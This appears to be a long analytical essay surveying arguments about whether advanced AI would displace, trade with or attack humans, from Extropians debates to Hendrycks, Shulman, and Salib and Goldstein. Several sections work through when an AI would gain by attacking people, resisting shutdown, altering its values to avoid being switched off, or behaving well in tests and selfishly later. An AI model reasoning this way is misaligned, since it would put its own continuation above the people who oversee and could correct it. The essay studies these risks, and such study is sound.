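Reproduction explains a great deal once machines copy themselves imperfectly, but it's less clear that a superintelligence would allow imperfect copies. Minsky noted that many computers keep spare copies of their most critical programs and routinely check them, and suggested that animals never evolved anything similar because it would stop mutation. A machine could check its copies in the same way to preserve its goals. Billions of machines might then share one goal, and their treatment of people would depend on it. Minsky expected explicit plans and the inheritance of acquired traits to replace slow Darwinian evolution. Moravec's doubt about foresight is the best reply to this. Exact copying preserves a machine's goals only as long as the machine doesn't improve itself, and a machine that redesigns its own mind may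 not be able to check that the new mind has the same goals.

### Den Otter's lone superintelligence

Pre-emption needs neither copies nor variation. A list member who posted as den Otter set out the argument on 1 August 1999, after Max More had asked why a superintelligence should see uploaded humans as harmful rivals and not as partners for exchange. Den Otter reasoned as follows:

1. A superintelligence can expand and redesign itself at will. If it meets an obstacle, it can build more hardware or try new ways of thinking, and since it is practically immortal it has time to find a solution.
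2. It does not need company, because it can delete the urge for it or create another mind.
3. Peers are therefore worth nothing to it.
4. Other superintelligences may have goals that include harming it, and they use resources that it may need. Their value is now negative.
5. A rational entity seeks positive value, so it will try to limit the number of its actual and potential competitors.

Den Otter thought a machine would only have to be very powerful, not omnipotent, for this to apply, and described cooperation as something for "the weak and limited".

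The argument depends mostly on self-sufficiency. A machine that can solve any problem alone may still save effort by getting the answer from a peer that has already solved it. Den Otter could reply that an immortal machine is in no hurry, but a young superintelligence would run on power stations and chips that people build and maintain, so it would need others until it had an industry of its own. At best, the argument applies only after that point.

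The second step is also in tension with the fourth. A mind that the machine created for company would be a peer, and might turn out to have dangerous goals. The machine could avoid this only by making sure of what the new mind wanted. But a machine that understood minds well enough to do that might also be able to check the intentions of a rival that agreed to inspection, and would then have less to fear from living alongside it.

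Den Otter explicitly assumed that resources would be limited. If they are, a machine loses resources to a rival, but it can also lose resources by trying to remove that rival. If two equal machines each control half of everything and one attacks, it has an even chance of gaining the whole and an even chance of losing its half. On average it ends up with half, minus the damage, so it does better to keep the peace unless it expects the other to strike first. A machine that is sure to win can attack and gain nearly everything its rival holds. Pre-emption therefore makes most sense for a machine that is far ahead, which makes a hard takeoff more dangerous than a close race.

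The argument applies poorly to humans because they are not a superintelligence's peers. They use few resources by its standards and can do it little harm unless they build a rival AI. They matter mainly as potential competitors, as did the people in More's question, since uploads might improve themselves until they were superintelligences too. But a machine could prevent this by forbidding uploading. Moravec's voters do something similar when they make people leave the Earth before growing past human limits. Den Otter's reasoning leads to a world in which nobody else may become powerful. That would be bad, but the conclusion that a superintelligence would kill everyone requires the further claim that killing people would take fewer resources or be safer than controlling them.

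Den Otter concluded that people should enhance themselves to a posthuman level before experimenting with strong AI. One reason to doubt this conclusion is that the argument applies to any self-sufficient mind, so the first person to become self-sufficient would have the same motive to hold everyone else back.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The argument from selection has lasted longer in the literature than den Otter's. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave it a general form that does not depend on superintelligence or a sudden takeoff. He argued that competition between companies and between states may be the dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

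He based the claim that selection applies to AI on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

| Condition | How AI systems could meet it, according to Hendrycks |
|---|---|
| Variation: individuals differ | Different users adapt AI agents to different tasks, with stronger or weaker constraints |
| Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones | Developers reuse designs and data, and AIs imitate or design other AIs |
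| Differential fitness: some variants spread faster | Users copy and adopt the more accurate, efficient or persuasive systems |

Nothing here depends on genes. Hendrycks pointed to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, and w is how many successors it leaves. A bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures how much successors differ from the individuals they came from.

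Hendrycks's main example of a useful but harmful trait is a weak constraint. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might tell its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and a few things more, so it will sometimes do better. If half of all agents started out lax in this way, and each lax agent left 10% more successors than a strict one, over 99% of agents would be lax after fifty generations. Hendrycks thought several AI generations might fit into minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

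In his view, the forces that make animals cooperate might make AIs kinder to one another but would not help people much. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer, and people rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. Kin selection favours helping a relative if the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper, and humans are far more closely related to cows than to any AI. Selection between groups would favour groups made up only of AIs once people slowed down the groups that included them.

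Hendrycks contrasted his "fitness convergence", which concerns the agents that remain after competition, with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would choose to pursue shared instrumental goals such as gaining resources. The two can lead to different predictions, because an agent that hoards power may spread less than one that gives some of it to varied offspring, and a machine obsessed with making paperclips would do badly against rivals that were not. Selection could therefore lead a population of AIs to use ever more energy and matter even if few of its members sought power.

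This argument depends heavily on a broad sense of the word "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses it for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI counts as selfish if it helps to develop more intelligent AIs that people find harder to understand. Hendrycks also counts an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without work, even if the AI has no idea what a human is. That standard would also cover earlier machines such as the power loom. Competition plausibly favours such systems, but a further argument is needed to show that they would go on to take the resources people need to live.

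### Who does the selecting

People choose which AI systems to build, buy and permit, so AIs might evolve more like domesticated dogs than like wild lions. Hendrycks answered that competition constrains these choices. When a company picks the most competitive system because it must keep up with its rivals, the effect is the same as natural selection, and he thought nearly all industrial AI development worked this way. He also thought that a clever agent could behave well in tests and selfishly later, and that people might come to depend on some systems too heavily to reject them.

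This reply shows that people's choices are under pressure, but not in which direction. In one of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology, Chrome displaced Internet Explorer because it was faster, safer and more reliable, so competition gave users a better product. Human choice affects the sign of the first term in the Price equation, because lax agents leave fewer successors if buyers avoid them. The argument is strongest where buyers cannot tell a useful system from one that only appears useful, or where the harm falls on somebody else. For example, a firm may be happy with an AI that wins it cheap land or electricity, even if its neighbours pay more as a result.

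The second term depends on developers. They pass on the capabilities they want from one AI system to the next, but they can retrain a system to remove a trait they dislike. In the example above, if they found and corrected one in ten of the new lax agents in each generation, lax agents would slowly die out despite their advantage. Lewontin's retention condition is easy to satisfy because it requires only some resemblance between generations. Predicting that a harmful trait will spread also requires showing that correction is weaker than the trait's advantage. Correction would have to work on agents that hide the trait, and Hendrycks doubted this most.

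Variation among AIs could also be low. Hendrycks imagined a single responsible laboratory selling human-level AI so cheaply that nobody else develops their own. The laboratory's intentions would then shape almost every AI agent in the world. He thought this highly improbable, but it illustrates that a million copies of one system are not a million competing designs. He argued that the danger is greater when there are many different AIs, they adapt quickly and competition is fierce. He asked companies and states to cooperate to reduce that competition.

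Hendrycks also suggested that AIs could help police other AIs, as Moravec's law-abiding corporations were supposed to. He called such a coalition a "Leviathan". It would fail if one agent were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the members colluded against people.

### Losing resources without a hostile act

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on competition among the institutions that use AI, rather than among AI systems themselves. It argues that firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that don't, and that states face similar pressure from other states. The argument does not require AIs to reproduce or inherit selfish traits. People could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if each system does what its owner asks.

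The argument starts from why institutions serve people. Some reasons are explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Others are easy to overlook because they have always been there, such as an economy's need for workers and a government's need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Labour has received about 60% of the United States' national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its economy. If machines do the work, people lose their wages and with them much of their power as consumers. They also lose the ability to strike, and a government with automated police and soldiers no longer needs people who might refuse orders.

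Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if the economy grew a hundredfold while people's incomes stayed the same, anything that machines made more cheaply would become easier to afford, and entertainment could be almost free. But if the price of land rose in step with the economy, the same income would buy a hundredth as much land, and food and housing could be out of reach.

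This is Moravec's bidding war again, with more attention to how people might lose the means to resist it. People who own land, or shares in the AI companies, would gain from the same rise in prices. Those who depend on wages would need help from the state, as Moravec proposed, but Kulveit and colleagues think such help has a hidden drawback. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would no longer need productive citizens, who would depend on it for their income. They compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although its government still needs human workers and soldiers.

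People would presumably notice some of this and object, but Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure in one area to weaken resistance in the others, as when companies use profits from automation to influence voters and lawmakers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this account one-sided because its feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has already happened. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, the expectation of powerful AI could produce mass movements and political conflict before the technology arrives.

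This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to resist, including limits on AI influence and measures of how much control people have left, though they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed. To work, it has to come while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Jedlička expects social conflict to make AI's course branch, reverse or change abruptly, and some of those changes could leave people worse off than a gradual decline.

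## The view that trade and law would protect people

Competition with machines would not necessarily ruin people if machines gained more by trading with people than by taking what they have, or if machines relied on the same property laws as people do.

### More's reply to den Otter

In late July 1999 den Otter told the Extropians mailing list that a superintelligence would have no rational reason "to allow or create competition". On 28 July More replied that this argument treated the economy as zero-sum. By the same reasoning, he wrote, adults should keep children ignorant, because educated children will compete with them. He thought a richer Africa would add massively to the world's output of ideas, goods and services, and that a superintelligence could see uploaded humans in the same way.

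More granted that den Otter's conclusion might follow if omnipotence were possible, but he considered omnipotence a religious idea. He argued that any less powerful being should benefit from exchange. But he also wrote that some superintelligences might well want to wipe people out, and that people should face them from a position of strength. Like den Otter, he preferred enhancing human intelligence to building independent superintelligences.

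More was right that economies are not zero-sum, but both of his examples concern people who can be expected to produce more than they consume. An educated child usually repays the cost of their upbringing and schooling, and African countries grow richer by producing more. People living beside a superintelligence might not produce more than they consume, since their work could be worth very little to it while their food and land stayed as costly as ever.

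### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in one hour an AI can either write 1,000 pages of software or use a robot to clean 100 solar panels. A person can write 1 page or clean 2 panels. The AI is far better at both jobs, but each panel it cleans costs it 10 pages of software, while each panel the person cleans costs the person half a page. Any price between half a page and 10 pages leaves both better off. At 4 pages a panel, an hour of the person's work has these results:

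| | Without trade | With trade | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Writes 1 page | Cleans 2 panels and receives 8 pages | 7 pages |
| The AI, which needs 2 panels cleaned | Gives up 20 pages of its own work | Pays 8 pages | 12 pages |

If the AI becomes a thousand times better at both jobs, it still gives up 10 pages for each panel, so it still gains from the trade. But the gain is still only 12 pages, and the AI can now write a million pages in the same hour.

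The trade also depends on the AI's time being scarce. An AI that can copy itself does not have to stop writing software to clean panels. Suppose running another copy and its robot for an hour takes resources worth 10 pages. That copy can clean two panels in 72 seconds, using resources worth 0.2 pages, so the AI would offer a person at most 0.2 pages for the same job. The person would refuse, because cleaning two panels by hand takes an hour, and they could write a page in that time.

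### The cost of upkeep

The standard example leaves out the resources the person uses. The AI in the table gains 96 pages from trading with one person for an eight-hour day. Growing that person's food takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland, at the world average. Sunlight in a sunny place averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and solar panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity, so panels covering the same land could supply up to 80 kilowatts. If the AI and its robot need that much power, the land could run another copy around the clock, and that copy could write 24,000 pages a day, or 250 times what the AI gains from the trade.

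Let T be what the AI gains by trading with the person, R what it could produce with the resources the person uses, and K the cost of taking those resources and putting them to work, all over the same period. The AI does better by replacing the person when

R − K > T

In the example R is 24,000 and T is 96, so almost all of the person's safety has to come from the cost K, which includes the hardware for the new copy, any damage from a fight and any punishment for theft. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made the same comparison in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She wrote that once a replacement would use a person's resources well enough to cover the costs of theft and replacement, "the human is better dead" from the machine's point of view. She added that this reasoning is about one powerful AI facing one person, and may not hold for many of each.

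Even if nobody steals, people might not earn enough to cover their upkeep, as in Moravec's bidding war. The worker in the example earns 64 pages a day, but an AI might pay thousands of pages a day to rent the land that feeds the worker. Comparative advantage guarantees that human work is worth something, but not that it pays enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but their feed cost more than their work was worth, and they owned no pasture. A person who owned land could live well on the rent without working.

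A shortage of energy and hardware makes an AI more willing to pay for human labour, because its own time is worth more, but it also gives the AI more to gain from taking people's land. If energy and hardware are plentiful, the AI has less reason to take the land but also less use for the workers. More's argument is therefore strongest while machines still need work that only people can do.

### Why people do not trade with ants

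A common reply to the hope that trade would protect people is that people do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argued that this reply mistakes the reason people don't. Ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to small cracks, looking for smoke inside walls and chasing other insects off crops. People can't get these services by force, and can take only some dirt and a few crumbs from ants.

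Grace then estimated whether ants would be worth paying. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. She allowed $5 to attract the ants away from foraging. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which she guessed was more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could sweep the cafeteria for about $5 a day, while light human cleaning costs around $35 an hour. On these figures, ants easily pass the upkeep test, even on a job where they have little advantage over people.

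Grace concluded that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants what they want or promise them something in return, and an ant may not remember a bargain it made five minutes ago. A superintelligence could talk to people, so the comparison fails on this point. People also wouldn't need to understand everything the machine thinks. If ants could understand only that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

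Grace conceded that ants can do many things people can't, whereas people may eventually have no skill that AI systems lack. She still expected human niches to last for a while, since AI could become very powerful before it could do everything people do.

Her example of the house also shows a weakness in trade as protection. In some of the bargains that ants could make with people, the ants would agree to leave the house in return for not being killed. This is better for them than extermination, but it gives them no claim to the house, and it lasts only as long as killing them is more trouble than talking to them. People who had nothing else to offer a superintelligence might have to give up the surface of the Earth on the same terms.

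### Law among machines

Robin Hanson expected that people would eventually have few useful skills, and looked to property rights to protect them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he described asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in future. Most wanted robots that were weak, short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop the same month, two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots should above all have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

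Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want cheap goods, demand for their skills, and little risk of theft or violence. They would not choose a country because its people were stupid or gave the right answers in a survey of values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about demand for their skills but just as much about theft. Hanson compared people living among vastly more capable robots to these retirees. They would have little to sell, but could live on what they owned as long as the robots respected their property. He expected the robots to do so if the same law kept the peace among robots and between robots and people.

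In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argued that modest savings now could keep many descendants alive if property rights stay secure, because interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence. Savings that earn 5% a year after inflation grow about 130-fold in a century, but they would have to keep pace with the price of land and energy. Hanson named war and theft as remaining dangers.

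The comparison with retirement leaves out one reason why pensioners are safe. Workers expect to grow old, and many have elderly parents, so abolishing the property of the old would take from their families and their future selves. Machines will not turn into humans, so they would need some other reason to include people in the law.

### When the strong have reason to keep the law

Members of the Extropians list saw that a balance of power might protect people. In December 1998 Brown wrote that he trusted no single being with unlimited power. He thought people were more likely to come through the Singularity well if a large community of near-equals brought it about, because its members would constrain one another.

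Grace, who at first doubted that law could restrain AIs far more powerful than people, worked out in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* how such constraints might operate. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants and everyone bears the cost of constant conflict. Law lets a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack, so that anyone who tries to dominate a weaker party faces a much stronger one. She gave two reasons why this could be stable among agents without any human sympathy:

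- Anyone who wants to break the law needs a majority to break it at the same moment. Plotters must recruit widely without being reported, and everyone they approach risks punishment for keeping quiet.
- A successful robbery sets a precedent. If 60 of 100 equally powerful agents rob the other 40, nothing stops 31 of the 60 from robbing the remaining 29. Each of the 60 then has nearly an even chance of being a victim next time, so many of them should refuse to join in the first place.

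This argument could still hold if machines were far more powerful than people. If many machines hold most of the power and each fears the others, the law can survive even though people are too weak to help enforce it. But the law offers no protection from an agent stronger than the rest of the world combined, and Grace thought that three agents with half the world's power could organise a takeover more easily than millions could.

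The precedent is also much weaker when the victims are human. The line between humans and machines is easy to see, so machines could rob only people, and no machine would have much reason to fear being next. Grace recommended blurring that line with a wide range of robots and human-machine combinations, many small ties of trade and friendship, and a single legal system for everyone. She thought separate laws for humans and machines would be a terrible idea because they would mark in advance where protection could end.

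Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the underlying question in blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked what makes the winner of a competition pull far ahead of everyone else. The gap widens if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors buy inputs from one another, share standards and learn from each other's leaked information. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced smaller gaps than some earlier innovations, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily, and he found this encouraging.

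Hanson's main test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, much as a seed AI would, and it had a large head start, but it never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought this was because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky agreed with the list of factors, but thought that self-improvement and cumulative advantage mattered most and explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

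Engelbart's project is weak evidence about a machine that redesigns its own mind, because his tools did not make his human engineers any more intelligent. But the case for law depends on Hanson being right that no single machine would outgrow all the others. A machine that did would not need law to protect it from the others, so it would have no reason to keep a law that also protects people.

Others criticised Hanson's preference for law over values. One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and added that the law would have to prevent any central power from forming. Another argued that people who could build robots to obey the law could give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that people would gain far more from an economy whose main goal was to please them than they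 do from trading with the existing one.

Hanson answered in *Chalmers Reply #2* that good values are much harder to secure. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those systems created, would always have certain benign values. Hanson thought it "far easier, safer and more workable" for older generations to pay younger ones to keep specific loyalties, and to enforce the contracts. A reader objected that property is itself a social convention. That is fair, but conventions can be stable when powerful parties rely on them, as Grace's argument shows. Hanson's proposal also needs somebody to enforce the contracts after the older generation has lost its power, so it still needs a balance among machines.

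### When aggression pays

Even a machine with a use for people's property may find fighting for it too risky. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2009) set out an early version of instrumental convergence. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening when an AI could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win and also has less reason to fight. Shulman compared the AI's expected utility from cooperation with its utility from successful and failed aggression.

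Let S be the utility of successful aggression, F that of failed aggression and C that of cooperation, and let p be the chance that an attack succeeds. An attack is worth p × S + (1 − p) × F on average, so it beats cooperation when

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

The threshold depends heavily on the AI's goals. In the table, total success is worth 1 to the AI, and failure, in which people shut it down, is worth 0.

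| Goal and terms of cooperation | C | Attack pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| A satiable goal, which a small share of resources satisfies to 99% | 0.99 | 99% |
| A goal that grows in proportion to resources, with 1% of them under cooperation | 0.01 | 1% |
| The same goal, with 10% of resources under cooperation | 0.1 | 10% |
| Any goal, if people will shut the AI down anyway | 0 | 0% |

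Shulman suggested two ways to use this if nobody can build robustly safe AIs. Developers could build systems whose demands they can satisfy with few resources, which moves an AI towards the top row. People could also credibly commit to terms that narrow the gap between what an AI gains from cooperation and what it gains from successful aggression. The commitment matters even for an AI with modest demands. If it expects people to keep the bargain only nine times in ten, its expected utility from cooperation falls to about 0.89, and an attack with a 95% chance of success becomes worthwhile.

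Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the idea to systems that developers might build soon. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its behaviour a high score, which developers could easily provide. But Redwood Research warns that AIs with unintended wants, even easily satisfied ones, would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. Under the formula, an AI that gets 99% of what it wants still gains by attacking if it is 99.9% sure to win.

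Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a superintelligence would be satiable. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine one that cares about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things. If any of its preferences are open-ended, it would have more resources for them if it did not share the universe. But an open-ended goal can lower the threshold only slightly. If an AI has 99 satiable goals and one open-ended goal, all with equal weight, and cooperation satisfies the 99 completely and the last to 1%, C is still 0.99. The open-ended goal then changes the AI's choice only if success is nearly certain, which is the case Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind.

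An AI's patience also affects whether it would do better to attack or cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that people may shut down and derives a threshold above which confronting them is the better choice. The threshold depends on quantities that include the probability of shutdown and the AI's discount factor, which is how much it values later rewards relative to immediate ones. For example, suppose a cooperative AI earns one unit of reward per period and faces a 1% chance of shutdown after each. A successful attack would remove this risk, while a failed one would end its rewards at once. If each period counts for half as much as the one before, the AI should attack only if it is at least 99% likely to win. If each counts for 99% as much as the one before, a chance just above 50% is enough.

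### Legal rights for AIs

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, worry about the situation in the last row of the table above, where people will shut the AI down anyway. They made their proposal in 2024, and the *Virginia Law Review* published the final version, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). Under present law, the company that made an AI owns it. If the AI's goals differ even partly from the company's, the company has good reason to retrain it or replace it with a better match, and the state will back the company if the AI resists. The AI therefore has good reason to disable people before they disable it.

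Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, each treated as a single player. For humans, an attack includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
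| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have gotten 3,000 by staying peaceful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AIs with penalties doesn't help, because they already expect to lose everything.

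Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make AIs work, but would treat them less badly. They model this as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs that obey. AIs then get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so they obey. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone.

This peace is fragile because the transfer must give AIs more than 1,000 and leave humans with more than 3,000, which is possible only if the total is above 4,000. If exploiting AIs yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that costs humans money every day. And if humans became kinder and left AIs alone, AIs could gain 2,000 by attacking, so in this model humans are safe only while they exploit AIs.

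"AI Rights for Human Safety", by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Courts could not enforce a contract not to start a war, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a suit, but they can enforce small bargains that leave both sides better off. For example, people might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Over time, billions of such bargains could be worth far more than anything an attacker could seize today. Rights would also make punishment effective, since a court could take away an AI's property.

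This is More's argument with a mechanism for keeping promises, and it has the same weak point. An AI that attacked could invest what it took and run more copies of itself. Suppose a peaceful AI starts with 3,000 units of wealth and trade lets them grow by 10% a year, while an AI that attacks starts with 5,000 but can manage only 5% without people. The peaceful AI catches up after eleven years. But if the attacker could also grow at 10% without people, it would stay two-thirds richer forever. So the AI does better by attacking if people add too little to its growth to make up for the resources they use.

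Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain economically productive for longer than most commentators think. People may stay better than AIs at some valuable tasks. After that, they may keep a comparative advantage, because AI labour could become so valuable that AIs leave less valuable work to people. The resources people need to live limit this second reason, because AI labour would be that valuable only while the energy and hardware behind it were scarce, which is also when AIs would have the most to gain from people's land.

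Even very profitable trade would not make peace the only stable outcome. Suppose trade raises the value of peace to 6,000 for each side and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Peace is then better than attacking a peaceful partner, but an AI that expects an attack still prefers to strike. It does better by staying peaceful only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%, so the AI can be more suspicious of humans and still prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein also expect law to help the two sides coordinate on peace by leading each to expect it from the other.

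AIs may be harder to reassure when they face thousands of companies and governments rather than a single human party. Salib and Goldstein note that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. One company might therefore break a peace that most people wanted to keep. Contract rights would help only if states were willing to enforce them against their own companies, even when an AI's goals were plainly not the ones its owner had paid for.

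The balance of power may also change while trade continues. An AI that would gain little by attacking today may earn enough through trade to win easily in ten years, and people who foresee this have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein reply that such fears arise in zero-sum rivalries and that trade gives both sides more to lose. They are right about the incentives while trade lasts, but people would still need to believe an AI that is growing stronger when it promises not to use its future strength against them. Trade could make that promise credible only if the AI expected to keep needing people.

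Salib and Goldstein limit their main claim to AIs of moderate power, a wide range around the human level in which an AI would run a real risk by going to war with humanity. They accept that a much stronger AI may need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them, although they think comparative advantage could give even some superintelligences a reason to trade. Contracts with people would give an AI little reason for restraint if it did not need them and could attack them safely. Other machines might still punish it for breaking the law, as Hanson hoped, if they were strong enough and had not agreed to exclude people from the law's protection.

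## The view that everything depends on what the machine values

A machine that needs nothing from people and fears no other machine will spare them only if its goals give it a reason to. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both accepted this in the late 1990s, but they disagreed about where a superintelligence would get its goals. Yudkowsky expected it to work out what was worth doing, whatever its makers had told it. Bostrom expected it to keep the goals it started with, so he wanted its makers to choose them carefully. They argued about this on the Extropians list from December 1998 to March 1999.

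### Whether imposed goals would last

Yudkowsky thought of goals as a kind of belief. In *Singularity Analysis*, he imagined an AI with some goals that it could justify and others that its programmers had imposed. The AI would re-examine all of them as it redesigned itself. True beliefs survive scrutiny better than false ones, and he held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", so he expected the justified goals to prevail. An imposed goal that faded at any stage would never come back. He saw an 85% chance that the justified goals were certain to prevail beyond some level of intelligence. He thought that people who expected to still enjoy chocolate after the Singularity were being wishful.

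The argument is strong if every redesign puts the goal at risk. If each redesign had a 1% risk of losing the goal, the goal would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 redesigns. But a machine that wanted to keep its goal could check it at each redesign. If checking cut the risk to one in a million per redesign, the goal would have a 99.95% chance of surviving all 500. Much therefore depends on whether the machine would want to keep its goal.

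In February 1999 Bostrom was editing a list of frequently asked questions, which suggested building respect for human well-being into AIs as part of an "inviolable moral code". Yudkowsky wanted the list to add that some people considered this a hideous mistake. Bostrom pointed out that even Moravec, who looked forward to machines superseding people, wanted laws requiring that robots be "securely nice in the first place". Bostrom's main argument, which Yudkowsky answered two days later, was that a being with a fundamental value by definition does not want to change it. It would not feel trapped by the value or look for a way around it.

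Bostrom illustrated what he meant by a fundamental value with RatioBot, a robot that moves around a computer screen. RatioBot has a list that assigns a number to each possible state of its world. It simulates every sequence of ten moves and carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest number. A slightly smarter robot, RatioBotII, looks further ahead and sets itself subgoals. It can revise its subgoals as it learns more, but the list expresses its fundamental values.

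Suppose the list gives state A 10 points and state B 2 points, and RatioBot could rewrite the list so that B scored highest. After the rewrite, the robot would head for B. But it has to judge the rewrite by its current list, on which B is worth only 2, so it leaves the list alone and heads for A. Bostrom allowed that changing one's values could be rational in what he called the "mind-scan" scenario, presumably one in which others can read a mind and treat it accordingly. If people would switch RatioBot off for having the wrong list, and being switched off is worth 0, the robot does better to rewrite the list and get 2 points.

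Yudkowsky replied that human minds do not work like RatioBot. He wrote that desires such as hunger stay fixed, but people can override them with purposes, which are propositions that can turn out to be untrue. His examples were religious conversion and his own history. His fundamental value had changed from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right".

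Bostrom thought that last value had almost no content, because it sounded like an instruction to do whatever is best. He agreed that fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but denied that people change them by rational choice. In his view, what people call their fundamental values are often closer to "official policies" than to what drives them. When Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom's own values were true, Bostrom answered, "I don't understand that sentence."

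The main disagreement was over whether values can be true or false. If they can, a more intelligent mind should correct its values along with its other mistakes, but if they can't, no discovery could show that RatioBot's list was wrong. Yudkowsky was right that argument can change what people live for, and an AI with a mind as disorderly as a human one might change in the same way. But people convert to many different values, so their conversions show only that values can drift, not that they converge. A machine whose values drift might lose concern for people as easily as gain it.

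### Acting without given goals

Yudkowsky advised programmers to leave out arbitrary goals. He called this rule the Prime Directive of AI, and any goal that broke it a "coercion". In September 1998 the writer Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal can know in advance what another intelligence will regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky thought it would be suicidal to conclude from this that programmers could add any coercions they liked.

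Yudkowsky applied the rule even to goals that looked natural. Michael Lorrey, another list member, proposed telling an AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest, and expected it to discover that this meant harming others as little as possible. Yudkowsky called this a moral prejudice, though a "wonderfully capitalistic" one, and asked whether the AI could have thought of it using only logic. Probably no goal could pass that test, because logic alone cannot determine which outcomes to prefer.

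Yudkowsky thought an argument from expected utility could fill the gap. As Bostrom summarised it, either objective values exist or they don't. If they don't, every action is worth zero. Let p be the probability that they exist, and V the value of an action if they do. The expected value of the action is then

p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV

The action that would have the highest value if objective values exist is the best choice whether the probability that they exist is 90% or 0.1%. Even a machine that thought objective values very unlikely would therefore lose nothing by searching for them, and it could make the search its goal until it found the real one.

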